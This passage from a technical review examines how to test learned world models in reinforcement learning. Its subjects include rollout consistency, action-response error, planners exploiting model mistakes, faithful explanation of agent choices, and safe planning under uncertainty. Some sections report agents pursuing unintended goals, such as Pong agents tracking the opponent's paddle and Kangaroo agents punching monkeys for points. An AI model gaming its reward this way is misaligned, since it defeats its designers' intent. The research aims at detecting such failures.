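Probes alone missed the faulty predictions because they test only what the vectors currently contain, not how the model updates them. Low consistency doesn't prove that an agent will fail. With a noisy encoder, consistency collapsed but the planner could still do well, probably because it used a new observation for each decision, so its errors had little time to grow.

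### High reward with poor rollouts

They then tested three real agents on Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher, in which a two-part arm has to touch a target. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn from rewards. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead with its model and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. The third, LeWM, learns a predictive model from recorded experience without rewards, and a separate planner then uses that model. Each agent learned either from the true physical state or from images, with four training runs for most combinations.

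The table shows some of the results for CartPole, where the highest possible reward is about 1,000.

| Agent and input | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, single images and true velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, single images and true velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

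The two versions of TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward, although one had a fairly good model and the other could predict almost nothing 30 steps ahead. With images, LeWM made accurate predictions but earned a low reward. Swinging up the pole takes longer than 30 steps, which last less than a second, so LeWM needed accurate predictions further ahead. TD-MPC2 could rely on its learned value instead.

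Models trained on images generally had worse rollouts than those trained on true states, partly because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The probes recovered positions well from image-trained models but were much less accurate for velocities. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocities along with the usual three images, TD-MPC2's consistency after 10 steps on CartPole rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, and LeWM's rose from 96.7% to 99.6%. DreamerV3's fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, possibly because its encoder received the velocities but the part that makes predictions did not.

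Missing velocities are only part of the explanation. In another test, the agents received the complete CartPole state with its variables scrambled by a reversible transformation, so no information was missing. LeWM solved the task only when the transformation had at most one layer. With two or three layers, both its consistency and its reward were poor.

To find out how much of TD-MPC2's success came from its world model, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its policy, reward and value networks and planned with only the frozen dynamics model. With a long enough lookahead, the models trained on true states scored about 900 on Pendulum and CartPole, as much as the complete agent. The models trained on images scored only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. Some of this drop may come from the probe that turned predicted vectors into positions for the planner, which may be less accurate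 when predictions have drifted. On Reacher, both kinds of model did well because the planner needed to look only one step ahead.

For the larger version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, the rank correlation between reward and consistency was only −0.11. In most tasks with a simulated walker, the agent earned nearly the maximum reward with a consistency close to zero. This agent received true states instead of images, so image input can't be the only cause of poor rollouts.

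The test recordings came from random actions, while each agent earned its reward in the narrower range of situations that its own behavior leads to. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the test on each agent's own episodes, consistency was still the same or lower in all but one case. Consistency also agreed fairly well with errors in physical units. The three main environments are deliberately simple and have no randomness, so these results are best read as counterexamples. They show that success doesn't imply an accurate model, but not that all latent models are inaccurate.

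### Actions the agent didn't take

A rollout test replays the actions in the recording, but an explanation of why the agent didn't do something else depends on how the model responds to other actions. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, test this directly. They run a simulator twice from the same state, changing the first action slightly the second time, and call the resulting difference in outcomes Δ. The model's predicted difference is Δ̂. The error is

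AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖,

averaged over many such pairs, with more weight on changes that have larger effects. Suppose a harder push moves a box 10 cm further. A model that predicts 6 cm has an error of 0.4. A model that ignores the change in the action has an error of 1, and one that predicts 25 cm has an error of 1.5. A constant mistake, such as always placing the box 2 cm too far left, cancels out because it affects both predictions.

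Gaggar and colleagues used this to compare kinds of training data. They took trained TD-MPC2 agents and retrained only the dynamics on 100,000 interactions of each kind. In one task, a robot arm pushes a cube to a goal, and in the other it inserts a peg into a box. The table shows the errors five steps ahead.

| Training data | Push: state error | Push: AP | Peg: state error | Peg: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
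| Expert demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Expert demonstrations with noisy actions | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Even grid over the workspace | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |

On the peg task, the model trained on plain demonstrations responded worse to changed actions than a model that ignored them. The state error can fail to show this problem at all. One step ahead on the same task, both models trained on demonstrations had a state error of 0.025, but AP was 0.89 for the model trained without noise and 0.65 for the one trained with it.

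Adding noise didn't always help. On the push task, it raised the error (AP) of predictions one step ahead from 0.76 to 1.31. Some of the measured error comes from the probe that converts vectors into positions, so even perfect predictions on that task would have an AP of 0.58 one step ahead and 0.37 five steps ahead.

The grid data covered the workspace most evenly but produced the worst models. Gaggar and colleagues suggest that the data were too thinly spread. The test also followed the paths of a trained agent, and many of the grid points were probably far from those paths. So broad coverage isn't enough without plenty of data near the situations in question.

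The main limitation is that someone has to return the environment to exactly the same state and try again. This is easy in a simulator, but a warehouse robot can't repeat a trip with the forklift in precisely the same place.

### New questions about the same environment

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a protocol that doesn't inspect the model. A learner first explores an environment without rewards or goals, and can restart it at any time. The learner then has to act in a modified version that poses a new question. It knows what type of question to expect but not the details, so memorizing a good policy for one task isn't enough.

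The AutumnBench benchmark consists of 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each. In prediction tasks, the learner sees a partly hidden recording and chooses what belongs in the last frame from six options. In change-detection tasks, one of the rules changes during play and the learner has to say when. In planning tasks, it has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement. In a warehouse version, the learner might have to work out where the forklift is while a shelf hides it, when the forklift's schedule changed, or how to reach a new delivery point. A robot that had learned only to take the corridor would fail all three tasks.

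Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, and the people did better in every environment. The comparison favors people, because their score on each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each language model had only one attempt. Newer language models are much better at learning unfamiliar games, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, so the gap may have closed.

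People and language models also explored differently. People restarted at least once in each of the 43 environments and often repeated similar actions afterwards, while Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of them. Warrier and colleagues think people used restarts to test hypotheses, but acknowledge that their data can't show whether this caused the higher scores. Some language models also kept applying a rule they had learned even after noticing evidence against it.

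Because the question is new, a good score is fairly strong evidence that the model is useful. A bad score is harder to interpret, since the learner may plan badly with an accurate model.

### How many safe trips are enough

All these tests are informative only about situations that resemble the test data. Coverage is how much of the environment the data include, and in the warehouse it is possible to calculate how much the robot needs. The shortcut is better than the corridor only if the collision probability p is below 1/30. If p were exactly 1/30 and the trips were independent, the probability of n trips in a row without a collision would be (29/30)ⁿ. For a clear record to support a lower p at 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 5%:

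(29/30)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(29/30) ≈ 88.4.

The robot therefore needs 89 clear trips. At the same confidence, ten clear trips rule out only values of p above about 26%, and at 26% the shortcut would be worth less than −7. If there is one collision, the robot needs 141 trips.

The test can also reject a good shortcut. If p is really 0.01, the shortcut is worth 7.4, but it has only a 41% chance of being clear on 89 trips in a row. Failing to reach 89 means the evidence is insufficient, not that the shortcut is bad.

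The assumption of independence matters more than the exact number. If all 89 trips took place in the morning, when the forklift is parked, they provide no evidence about the afternoon. Gathering the same evidence about the shortcut for each period separately takes 178 trips, and a second distinction, such as weekdays and weekends, doubles this to 356. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which would require more than 91,000 trips.

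A model can reduce this number by treating different situations alike. If the parcel's color makes no difference, trips with red and blue parcels can count toward the same 89. But the assumption that color makes no difference is a claim about the environment, so it needs evidence too.

### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

The figure of 89 trips applies to a single shortcut chosen before looking at the data. But a planner compares many options and picks the one that looks best in the model. Suppose the robot has tried five shortcuts ten times each, and each has a true collision probability of 0.1. Any one shortcut has a 35% chance of having no recorded collisions, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of the five has none. The model values that shortcut at 8 when it is really worth 2, and the planner chooses it because of this overestimate.

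The expected share of collisions is 10% for every shortcut, so the model's estimates are not too optimistic on average, but choosing among the shortcuts introduces optimism. To keep the overall chance of wrongly accepting a shortcut below 5%, the robot would need 136 clear trips through the one it accepts.

A planner that can choose any sequence of actions has far more than five options. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect with a common planning method. The method samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. In one task, the agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. After every round, they had the agent carry out the current best plan without replanning on the way.

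The plans reached the goal in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, but only 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted that they were getting closer to the goal. By round 30, the planner had replaced a working plan with a failing one in 52% of the problems it had solved at some point. This share was between 14% and 68% in seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, and at most 8% in the other six.

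In the two-room task, the model's predicted distance to the goal distinguished working plans from failing ones about as well as chance. Some of the failing plans used actions outside the range of the training data, where *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) also predicts large errors. But limiting actions to that range reduced the share of lost solutions only from 52% to 37%. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, the limit made no difference, because the planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted badly.

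A check on the plan's internal consistency worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer actions from the predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76%.

A more powerful planner doesn't necessarily exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared a model's predicted return with the return the agent received. At the shortest planning horizon, the model overestimated the return by 2.05 to 2.19 with every planner, including one that follows the model's gradients. Much of this error probably came from a value estimate that was optimistic by design. Still, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank policies but unsafe to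 optimize them in.

### Checking a readable model rule by rule

Rollout and action-response tests are simpler for a readable model than for a latent one. The readable model's predictions refer to named variables, so nobody has to train a probe or allow for its errors. An analyst can also check each variable separately and find, for example, that the robot's predicted position stays accurate while the forklift's drifts. WorldTest suits both kinds of model because it evaluates only the learner's behavior.

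Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's second condition is too strict for most readable models, because it rules out even harmless omissions such as the parcel's color. A better standard is Li, Walsh and Littman's condition for merging states without loss. A distinction test can help check this condition by revealing, for example, that a model without the time of day makes the same predictions for morning and afternoon when the real risks differ.

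The biggest advantage of a readable model is that people can check its rules one at a time. For example, an analyst can see that only one of the four recorded trips supports the rule that the robot collides when the forklift is running, and can choose the next trip to test that rule. A latent model may rest on equally thin evidence, but it has no list of rules that an analyst could use to find where the evidence is thin.

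Checking rules separately doesn't replace testing the whole model. Two rules that are each accurate may give a wrong prediction when they apply together, and in a model like OneLife's the prediction also depends on the rules' weights. Checking each rule also doesn't show which rules are missing. After ten safe trips, the robot's model has no rule about forklifts, yet all its rules agree with the record.

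## Whether the agent acts on the model that explains it

A world model can pass every test of fidelity and still play no part in the agent's choices. Suppose a manager is told that a robot took the corridor because the shortcut has a 10% risk of collision. Anyone can check the 10% figure by counting collisions, but data about the warehouse alone can't confirm that the robot chose the corridor because of that risk.

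### Planning with a model, training in it, or fitting it afterwards

An engineer can test the "because" by changing the model and watching what the robot does. Suppose the model has the correct collision probability of 0.1, and the robot takes the corridor. The engineer then changes the probability to 0, which raises the shortcut's value in the model from 2 to 8. What the robot does next depends on how it is connected to the model.

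| Connection | What the robot does after the change |
|---|---|
| The robot plans with the model before each trip | Takes the shortcut on the next trip |
| The policy trained on the model's rollouts and now acts alone | Keeps to the corridor until someone retrains it in the changed model |
| Someone fitted the model to a finished robot | Keeps to the corridor, because neither its choices nor its training involve the model |

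A planning robot chose the corridor by comparing 6 with 2, so reporting this comparison gives the actual cause of the turn. But the explanation has to include everything in the calculation. For TD-MPC2, that includes a learned estimate of later rewards, which can compensate for errors in its dynamics model. A planner that tries only some of the possible plans may also never try a particular route. If the software runs a longer search to produce the explanation, it may find a reason that played no part in the choice.

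Yu and colleagues expect their explanations to be more faithful because the policy trained on the same causal model. This is partly right, since a policy can't learn from simulated experience about a consequence that the simulation lacks. But after training, the policy is a separate network that chooses actions without the model. It may have learned a cue that merely accompanied the real cause in the rollouts, or it may still reflect an earlier version of the model. The causal graph can't show whether either happened, because it takes the action as an input and doesn't represent what caused it.

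A model fitted after the agent has been trained has the weakest connection to the agent's choices. If it predicts the environment accurately, people can use it to judge whether an action was good, but it is no evidence of why the agent took that action. Some post-hoc models predict the agent's choices instead of the environment. If they do so accurately, they are better evidence of the agent's reasons, but only in situations like those in the test.

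### The right facts and the wrong reason

Suppose again that the forklift runs only in the afternoon, when the shortcut's collision probability is 0.2, and that the warehouse lights are also on only in the afternoon. A robot without a world model has learned by trial and error to take the corridor when the lights are on and the shortcut when they are off. It earns an average of 7, the best possible.

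An engineer now fits a model to the warehouse and gets every number right. The shortcut is worth 8 in the morning and −4 in the afternoon, and the corridor is always worth 6. The model passes every rollout test, and its best route matches the robot's choice on every recorded trip. The model's explanation for an afternoon trip is that the robot took the corridor because the forklift was running. This is wrong because the robot responds to the lights, not the forklift.

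The mistake matters when the lights and the forklift stop changing together. If someone turns on the lights one dark morning, the manager expects the robot to take the shortcut, but it takes the corridor and earns 6 instead of 8. If the lights fail one afternoon, the manager expects the corridor, but the robot takes the shortcut, which is worth 10 points less. More data from ordinary days wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone has to change the lights without changing the forklift, or the reverse. The world model is still useful, because its named variables give the engineer a list of things to vary.

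### What the Pong agents were following

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a very similar case in Pong. Its agents, called SCoBots, base their decisions on quantities that people can name. The software lists the objects on the screen and calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A decision tree then uses these quantities to choose an action.

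In Pong, the tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle a more reliable cue.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents dropped to the level of random play. The ball moved as before, so even a perfect model of the game's dynamics would not have revealed the problem in advance. Saliency maps had shown the deep agents attending to the ball and both paddles, which had looked sensible.

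A screen without the opponent is unfamiliar to a deep agent, which may explain part of its collapse in performance. The researchers therefore also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. To fix the SCoBot, they removed the opponent from its list of objects. It then played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

Delfosse and colleagues call this a misaligned goal, but their test results fit two explanations. The agent may have been trying to match the opponent's height, or trying to return the ball but relying on a bad cue. The true dynamics are compatible with both, because they give the consequences of each action but not which ones the agent is pursuing.

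Kangaroo is a clearer case of an unexpected goal. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Deep agents and SCoBots without human guidance scored fairly well but didn't complete the level. An observer with a perfect dynamics model who assumed the agent was trying to reach the top might explain each punch as clearing the way. Adding the game's rewards to the model would correct this explanation, because the observer could then see that punching earns points. Adding rewards wouldn't help in Pong, where they had always favored returning the ball.

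SCoBots have no world model. Their decision trees show what the agent's choice of action depends on, which a model of the environment leaves out, but they don't predict what will follow the action.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

If an agent has no readable model, researchers can try to recover one from its behavior. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a model and a policy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) derives a model from a policy and its goals.

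They prove that an agent must contain an accurate world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. The proof applies to environments with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and transition probabilities that do not change over time. The agent must observe the whole state, choose its actions without randomness and accept new goals. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the entrance, then take the shortcut", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

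Their method is to give the agent a choice between two outcomes and observe its first action. Suppose the warehouse robot must take the shortcut 20 times. It succeeds if it first turns left and then has at most k collisions, or if it first turns right and then has more than k. It can't influence the collisions, so its first turn is effectively a bet on whether there will be more than k. If the true probability of a collision on each trip is 0.1, the chance of at most one collision is 39%, and the chance of at most two is 68%. An ideal robot therefore turns right when k is 1 and left when k is 2. The switch suggests about 2 collisions in 20 trips, or a probability of 0.1.

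If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The 20-trip goal has 41 steps, one for the first turn and two for each trip (an attempt and an outcome). For P = 0.1 and an ideal agent, the bound is 0.067, which is also the typical sampling error from watching 20 trips. At δ = 0.2 the bound is 0.075, and it falls to 0.024 with 200 trips, or 401 steps. An agent that reliably achieves longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

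The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound for the 41-step goal at δ = 0.2 is about 0.008, eight times P. An agent could be this competent without having learned that the event is possible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model, and that its policy is not enough to recover the transition probabilities.

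An experiment tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from recordings of random behavior, and those with more data could achieve longer goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the longest goal length at which an agent's average failure rate stayed low. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate. This is encouraging, although the environment was tiny, and even its model consists of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities.

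*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or can't observe the whole state. For a random agent, δ must be below 1/2 and the bound is looser, rising from 0.075 to about 0.18 in the 20-trip example with δ = 0.2. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to handle choices between two sequences, whereas the goals in the original theorem combine many.

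### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Someone could calculate the best response to every goal in advance and store the responses in a huge table. The method would recover the dynamics from this table, even though looking up a response involves no prediction.

The method also aims to recover the true dynamics, while an explanation needs the agent's own model of them. Richens and colleagues point out that the same questions can recover that model if the agent is instead assumed to act almost optimally according to it. Suppose the robot plans with a collision probability of 0 after ten safe trips. It then always bets on the smaller number of collisions, and the method returns 0, which matches the robot's model even though the true probability in the warehouse is higher.

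The original theorem still holds in this case, but it guarantees little. When k is 0, the robot bets that it will have no collisions in 20 trips. That bet has a 12% chance of winning, while the other bet has an 88% chance. Its δ is therefore at least 0.86, and the bound is at least 0.18, which easily allows an error of 0.1. The robot's answers alone don't show whether the result is a fact about the warehouse or about the robot, so someone has to compare the result with real trips to find out.

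Most agents pursue one fixed reward, which is a practical obstacle. For example, a robot that can only deliver parcels can't accept a goal such as "turn right and then have more than two collisions". The questioner also has to define the states, so the recovered model is only as readable as those definitions.

### Asking what an agent can do

Other researchers question an agent so that they can describe it to its users. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) learn planning rules with preconditions and effects from the agent's answers. The user supplies the vocabulary, and each question consists of a starting state and a plan. The agent runs the plan in a simulator and reports how many steps it could carry out and where it ended up.

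Even a small problem has many possible rule sets. An action's preconditions can require a fact to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, and its effects can make the fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, which leaves seven for every pair of a fact and an action. With five facts and two actions, there are 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, possible rule sets.

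The software narrows down the possible rule sets by starting with incomplete ones. It takes two that disagree about one fact, finds a plan for which they predict different results, and discards any that the agent's answer contradicts. Discarding an incomplete rule set also eliminates every complete one that contains it. For example, one rule set might require the forklift to be parked before the robot can take the shortcut, while another might not. The software would start the robot at the entrance with the forklift running and check whether the robot can get through. If every action has a single outcome and the vocabulary is adequate, the process reaches the correct rules.

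Because the answers come from a simulator, the rules describe what the actions do in the simulator, not what the agent predicts they will do. Verma and colleagues suggest that an agent with its own predictive model could answer from that model instead. The learned rules would then describe the agent's own predictions, which are closer to what an explanation should describe.

In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) describe an agent's capabilities rather than its single actions. A capability is a result the agent can achieve with its own planning or policy. The software gives the agent random tasks, translates the recorded states into the user's vocabulary, and treats each change between states as a possible capability. To find out when a capability works, it queries the agent about whether it can get from one state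 to another. In a game based on The Legend of Zelda, the software found that the agent can defeat a living monster when the player is next to it.

They tested this in four simple games, with agents that searched for plans and agents that followed hand-written policies. The policy agents usually needed more questions because many of the requested routes didn't match their policies. In a user study, people with the capability descriptions answered questions about behavior faster and more accurately than people who had only the agent's basic actions. The method assumes outcomes aren't random, but *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a later method that learns probabilities.

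A capability description helps a manager decide which jobs to give a robot, but it doesn't explain the robot's choices. A robot that can use both the corridor and the shortcut has both capabilities, regardless of why it prefers one. In the example with the lights, the description could be complete and correct without mentioning the lights.

### Changing a plan inside the network

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a representation by changing the representation and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes to match. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The agent has no explicit world model, but its network processes each observation in several rounds before the agent acts.

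Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent plans using two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They trained linear probes to read these facts from the network's activations at the position corresponding to each square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

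For the main test, they designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, of which the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate arrow to those at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route, compared with how often it did so when they added random directions of similar size.

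| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their results varied widely between runs, but the probe directions did better in every comparison. This is strong evidence that the arrows help determine the agent's moves. An explanation such as "it went left because it plans to push the box along the upper wall" therefore has support that a post-hoc model of the environment can't provide.

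However, Bush and colleagues recovered a plan, which is less than a world model. The arrows show what the agent is going to do, but they don't give a general rule for what would happen if it did something else. The researchers require a planning agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, and their evidence that this agent does so is mostly examples in which the arrows switch from a blocked route to a better one. They also chose which concepts to look for, and Sokoban's grid closely matches the structure of this network. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

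### Policies written from source code

Writing the policy as a program is another way to find out what an agent's decisions depend on. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra read the source code of each environment, wrote a policy and revised it after trial runs. The finished program acted without a language model.

These programs beat model-free reinforcement learning in 15 of 16 online tasks, all except a StarCraft battle between eight units and nine. In DoorKey, a small grid world, the coding agent needed an average of 1,789 steps in the environment to reach 80% success, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3. The programs were weaker at precise physical control. With only recorded data, the coding agent averaged 59.9 for simulated locomotion and 17.4 for fine manipulation with a robotic hand, while the best other methods averaged 80.6 and 34.8.

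Access to the source code only partly explains the small number of steps. Without it, the same coding agent still reached 100% success on DoorKey and the other three grid-world tasks. Across the 16 tasks, access to the code improved the score in eight, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. It also helped when the agent had to rely on recordings with few successful examples. In one kitchen task, the programs completed all four jobs in 92% of episodes with access to the code and 3% without it. The language model's training data may also have included some of these popular benchmarks.

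The finished policies are often easy to explain. In one StarCraft program, a ranged unit retreats if an enemy melee unit comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 during the few steps after the ranged unit fires. "It retreated because the enemy was 2 units away" is therefore an accurate account of what the program did. But the program doesn't show why the limit is 2.8. The coding agent chose that number, and its reasoning is much harder to inspect. The policy also doesn't consult the source code while it acts, so a change in the environment's rules affects its actions only after someone revises the policy. It therefore relates to the world model in the same way as a policy trained on rollouts, except that people can read it.

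Some of the programs aren't very readable either. For one locomotion task, the coding agent fitted a statistical regression to ten recorded runs, and a regression has no short list of rules that a reader can follow.

In this research, the world model is the environment's own code, so it is complete and exact. With a learned model, a coding agent could probably still turn readable dynamics into a readable policy. It would need more steps, though, because the reported counts leave out the experience needed to learn the dynamics. Scores might also be lower. If the robot's learned model contained no forklifts, the coding agent would write a policy that always takes the shortcut. The policy would be readable and its explanation faithful, but the robot would take the worse route. Trial runs in the real warehouse would reveal the mistake only if they included a collision.

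### What readable decisions cost

An agent that must base its decisions on readable variables can perform worse if those variables leave out relevant information. In the warehouse, a planner whose model lacks the time of day always takes the corridor and earns 6, while the opaque robot that follows the lights earns 7. Adding the time of day to the model would recover the lost point.

In simple environments, agents can act on an explainable model with little loss of performance. Yu and colleagues' causal model trained policies about as well as dense models did, and SCoBots matched or beat deep agents in all nine Atari games tested. But the comparison favored the SCoBots, because they received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory, and people removed irrelevant concepts and sometimes added rewards. In Skiing, the guided SCoBots reached human scores, but without guidance both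 they and the deep agents did worse than random play. When the researchers added errors to the object positions, a neural version of the agent did noticeably worse in only one game.

The choice of concepts matters more when the final decision also has to be readable. Removing the relations between objects clearly hurt the neural version's performance in one game and the decision trees' performance in six, because a decision tree can't easily calculate a distance from two positions, as a neural network can. Delfosse and colleagues note that their concepts don't cover the layout of a maze, which an agent needs in a game like Ms. Pac-Man. For precise physical control, the weak results of the written programs suggest that requiring readability may reduce performance much more, although they don't show how much of the gap is due to readability rather than the coding agent's limited skill.

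Designers can lose less reward by giving the policy a channel of unnamed information as well as the concepts. Some concept-based agents have such a channel, but Delfosse and colleagues left it out so that people could follow the whole decision. With it, the warehouse robot could use the lights to earn the extra point even if its named variables included neither the lights nor the time of day. The explanation the manager reads would then again omit what made the robot turn.

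## Acting safely when the model may be wrong

An agent that bases every decision on a readable model also acts on that model's mistakes. After ten clear trips, the warehouse robot's model rules out collisions, so the robot keeps taking a shortcut that the model values at 8 but that may be worth only 2. No set of tests can find every such error, so designers also try to limit the damage from those that remain. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these defenses and sorts them by whether they adjust the model's predictions, change how the agent plans or learns, or stop an action just before the agent takes it.

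### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same records, with different random starting points or different samples of the data. Each model predicts the result of an action. If the predictions differ widely, the data may not be enough to determine the result. The planner can then avoid the action, or subtract a penalty from its predicted reward, as a 2020 method called MOPO does.

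The spread measures lack of knowledge about the collision probability p, not the randomness of each trip. If thousands of trips had shown that p is 0.1, all the models would predict about 0.1 and the spread would be small, even though the outcome of the next trip would still be uncertain.

The warning fails when the models share a gap in their data. Suppose each model estimates p from ten trips drawn at random, with repeats, from the robot's ten recorded trips. If all ten were clear, every model gives p = 0 and the spread is zero. If one had ended in a collision, about 35% of the models would still give 0, while the others would give 0.1, 0.2 or more. This ensemble gives no warning until after the first collision. Neural networks with different starting weights may disagree about unfamiliar situations before a collision, but they are not guaranteed to.

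### Short rollouts

Errors build up over a rollout, so another defense is to keep rollouts short. The software starts from a recorded state and simulates only a few steps, often using a learned value estimate for the rewards after that. At 99% accuracy per step, a five-step rollout is free of errors 95% of the time, compared with 61% for 50 steps.

Keeping rollouts short does not prevent errors in the first few steps. The robot meets the forklift on the second step of the shortcut, so even a two-step rollout contains the mistake. A one-step rollout leaves the second step to the value estimate, which the robot learned from the same ten clear trips.

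### Planning for the worst case

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The software calculates the ranges from the recorded counts and a chosen level of confidence, then finds the policy with the best guaranteed value:

V(s) = maxₐ min_P [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and P can be any set of probabilities within the ranges.

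Finding the worst P is simple. Suppose an attempt at the shortcut ends in a delivery with probability 0.5 to 0.8, a return to the entrance with probability 0.1 to 0.4, and a collision with probability 0.05 to 0.2. The software first gives each outcome its lower limit, which leaves a probability of 0.35 to distribute. It then raises the worst outcome, a collision, to its upper limit of 0.2, which uses 0.15. The remaining 0.2 goes to the next worst, a return to the entrance, which rises to 0.3. Delivery stays at 0.5.

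In the original warehouse example, the only unknown is the collision risk p, and its 95% upper limit after ten clear trips is about 0.259. The shortcut's worst-case value is then 8 − 60 × 0.259, or about −7.5, while the corridor is worth 6, so the robot keeps to the corridor. The manager also gets a better explanation, because a risk of "between 0 and 26%" shows how little evidence there is, unlike an estimate of 0.

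If p is really 0.01, the robot loses 1.4 points per trip by being cautious. It also gathers no more evidence about the shortcut while it stays in the corridor, so the range for p never narrows unless someone arranges test trips, perhaps at low speed with a person watching. After 100 clear trips, the upper limit on p would be 0.0295 and the worst case for the shortcut would be 6.2 points, so the robot would switch to the shortcut.

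Larger models need much more data. If a model has 1,000 ranges and we want 95% confidence that all of them are correct, a simple correction allows each a 0.005% chance of being wrong. Ten clear trips then give an upper limit of 0.63.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the ranges don't show, for example, that the recorded trips were spread over the whole day. And an outcome that nobody included in the model has no range.

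### Accepting only safe changes

Worst-case planning can replace a policy that works well with one that is merely predictable. Safe policy improvement instead starts from a baseline policy already in use. As Delgrange explains, the software keeps a set of world models that fit the data and accepts a new policy only if it beats the baseline in all of them. If the corridor is the baseline, switching to the shortcut gains 2 − 60p. The gain is 2 if p is 0 but −13.5 if p is 0.259, so the software rejects the change.

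The two methods can disagree. Suppose the corridor has its own collision probability q, somewhere between 0 and 0.1, so its value is 6 − 60q. A route around the outside takes seven steps and is certainly safe, so it is worth 3. A worst-case planner takes the outside route, because the corridor could be worth 0. Safe policy improvement keeps the corridor, because switching would lose 3 points per trip if q is 0. But if q is really 0.1, the robot keeps following a bad baseline until it has more data.

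The classical methods assume a fixed set of records, a finite list of states, and enough records of every action in every state. One version keeps the baseline's action wherever there are too few records. These methods are impractical when the states are camera images.

### Small steps with a neural world model

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the idea to neural world models and to agents that are still learning. The paper starts with two ways an update can go wrong. In the first example, the old policy almost never enters a region where every reward is negative. The model can wrongly predict a reward of 20 there with hardly any effect on its average error, and a policy planned in the model then goes straight to that region.

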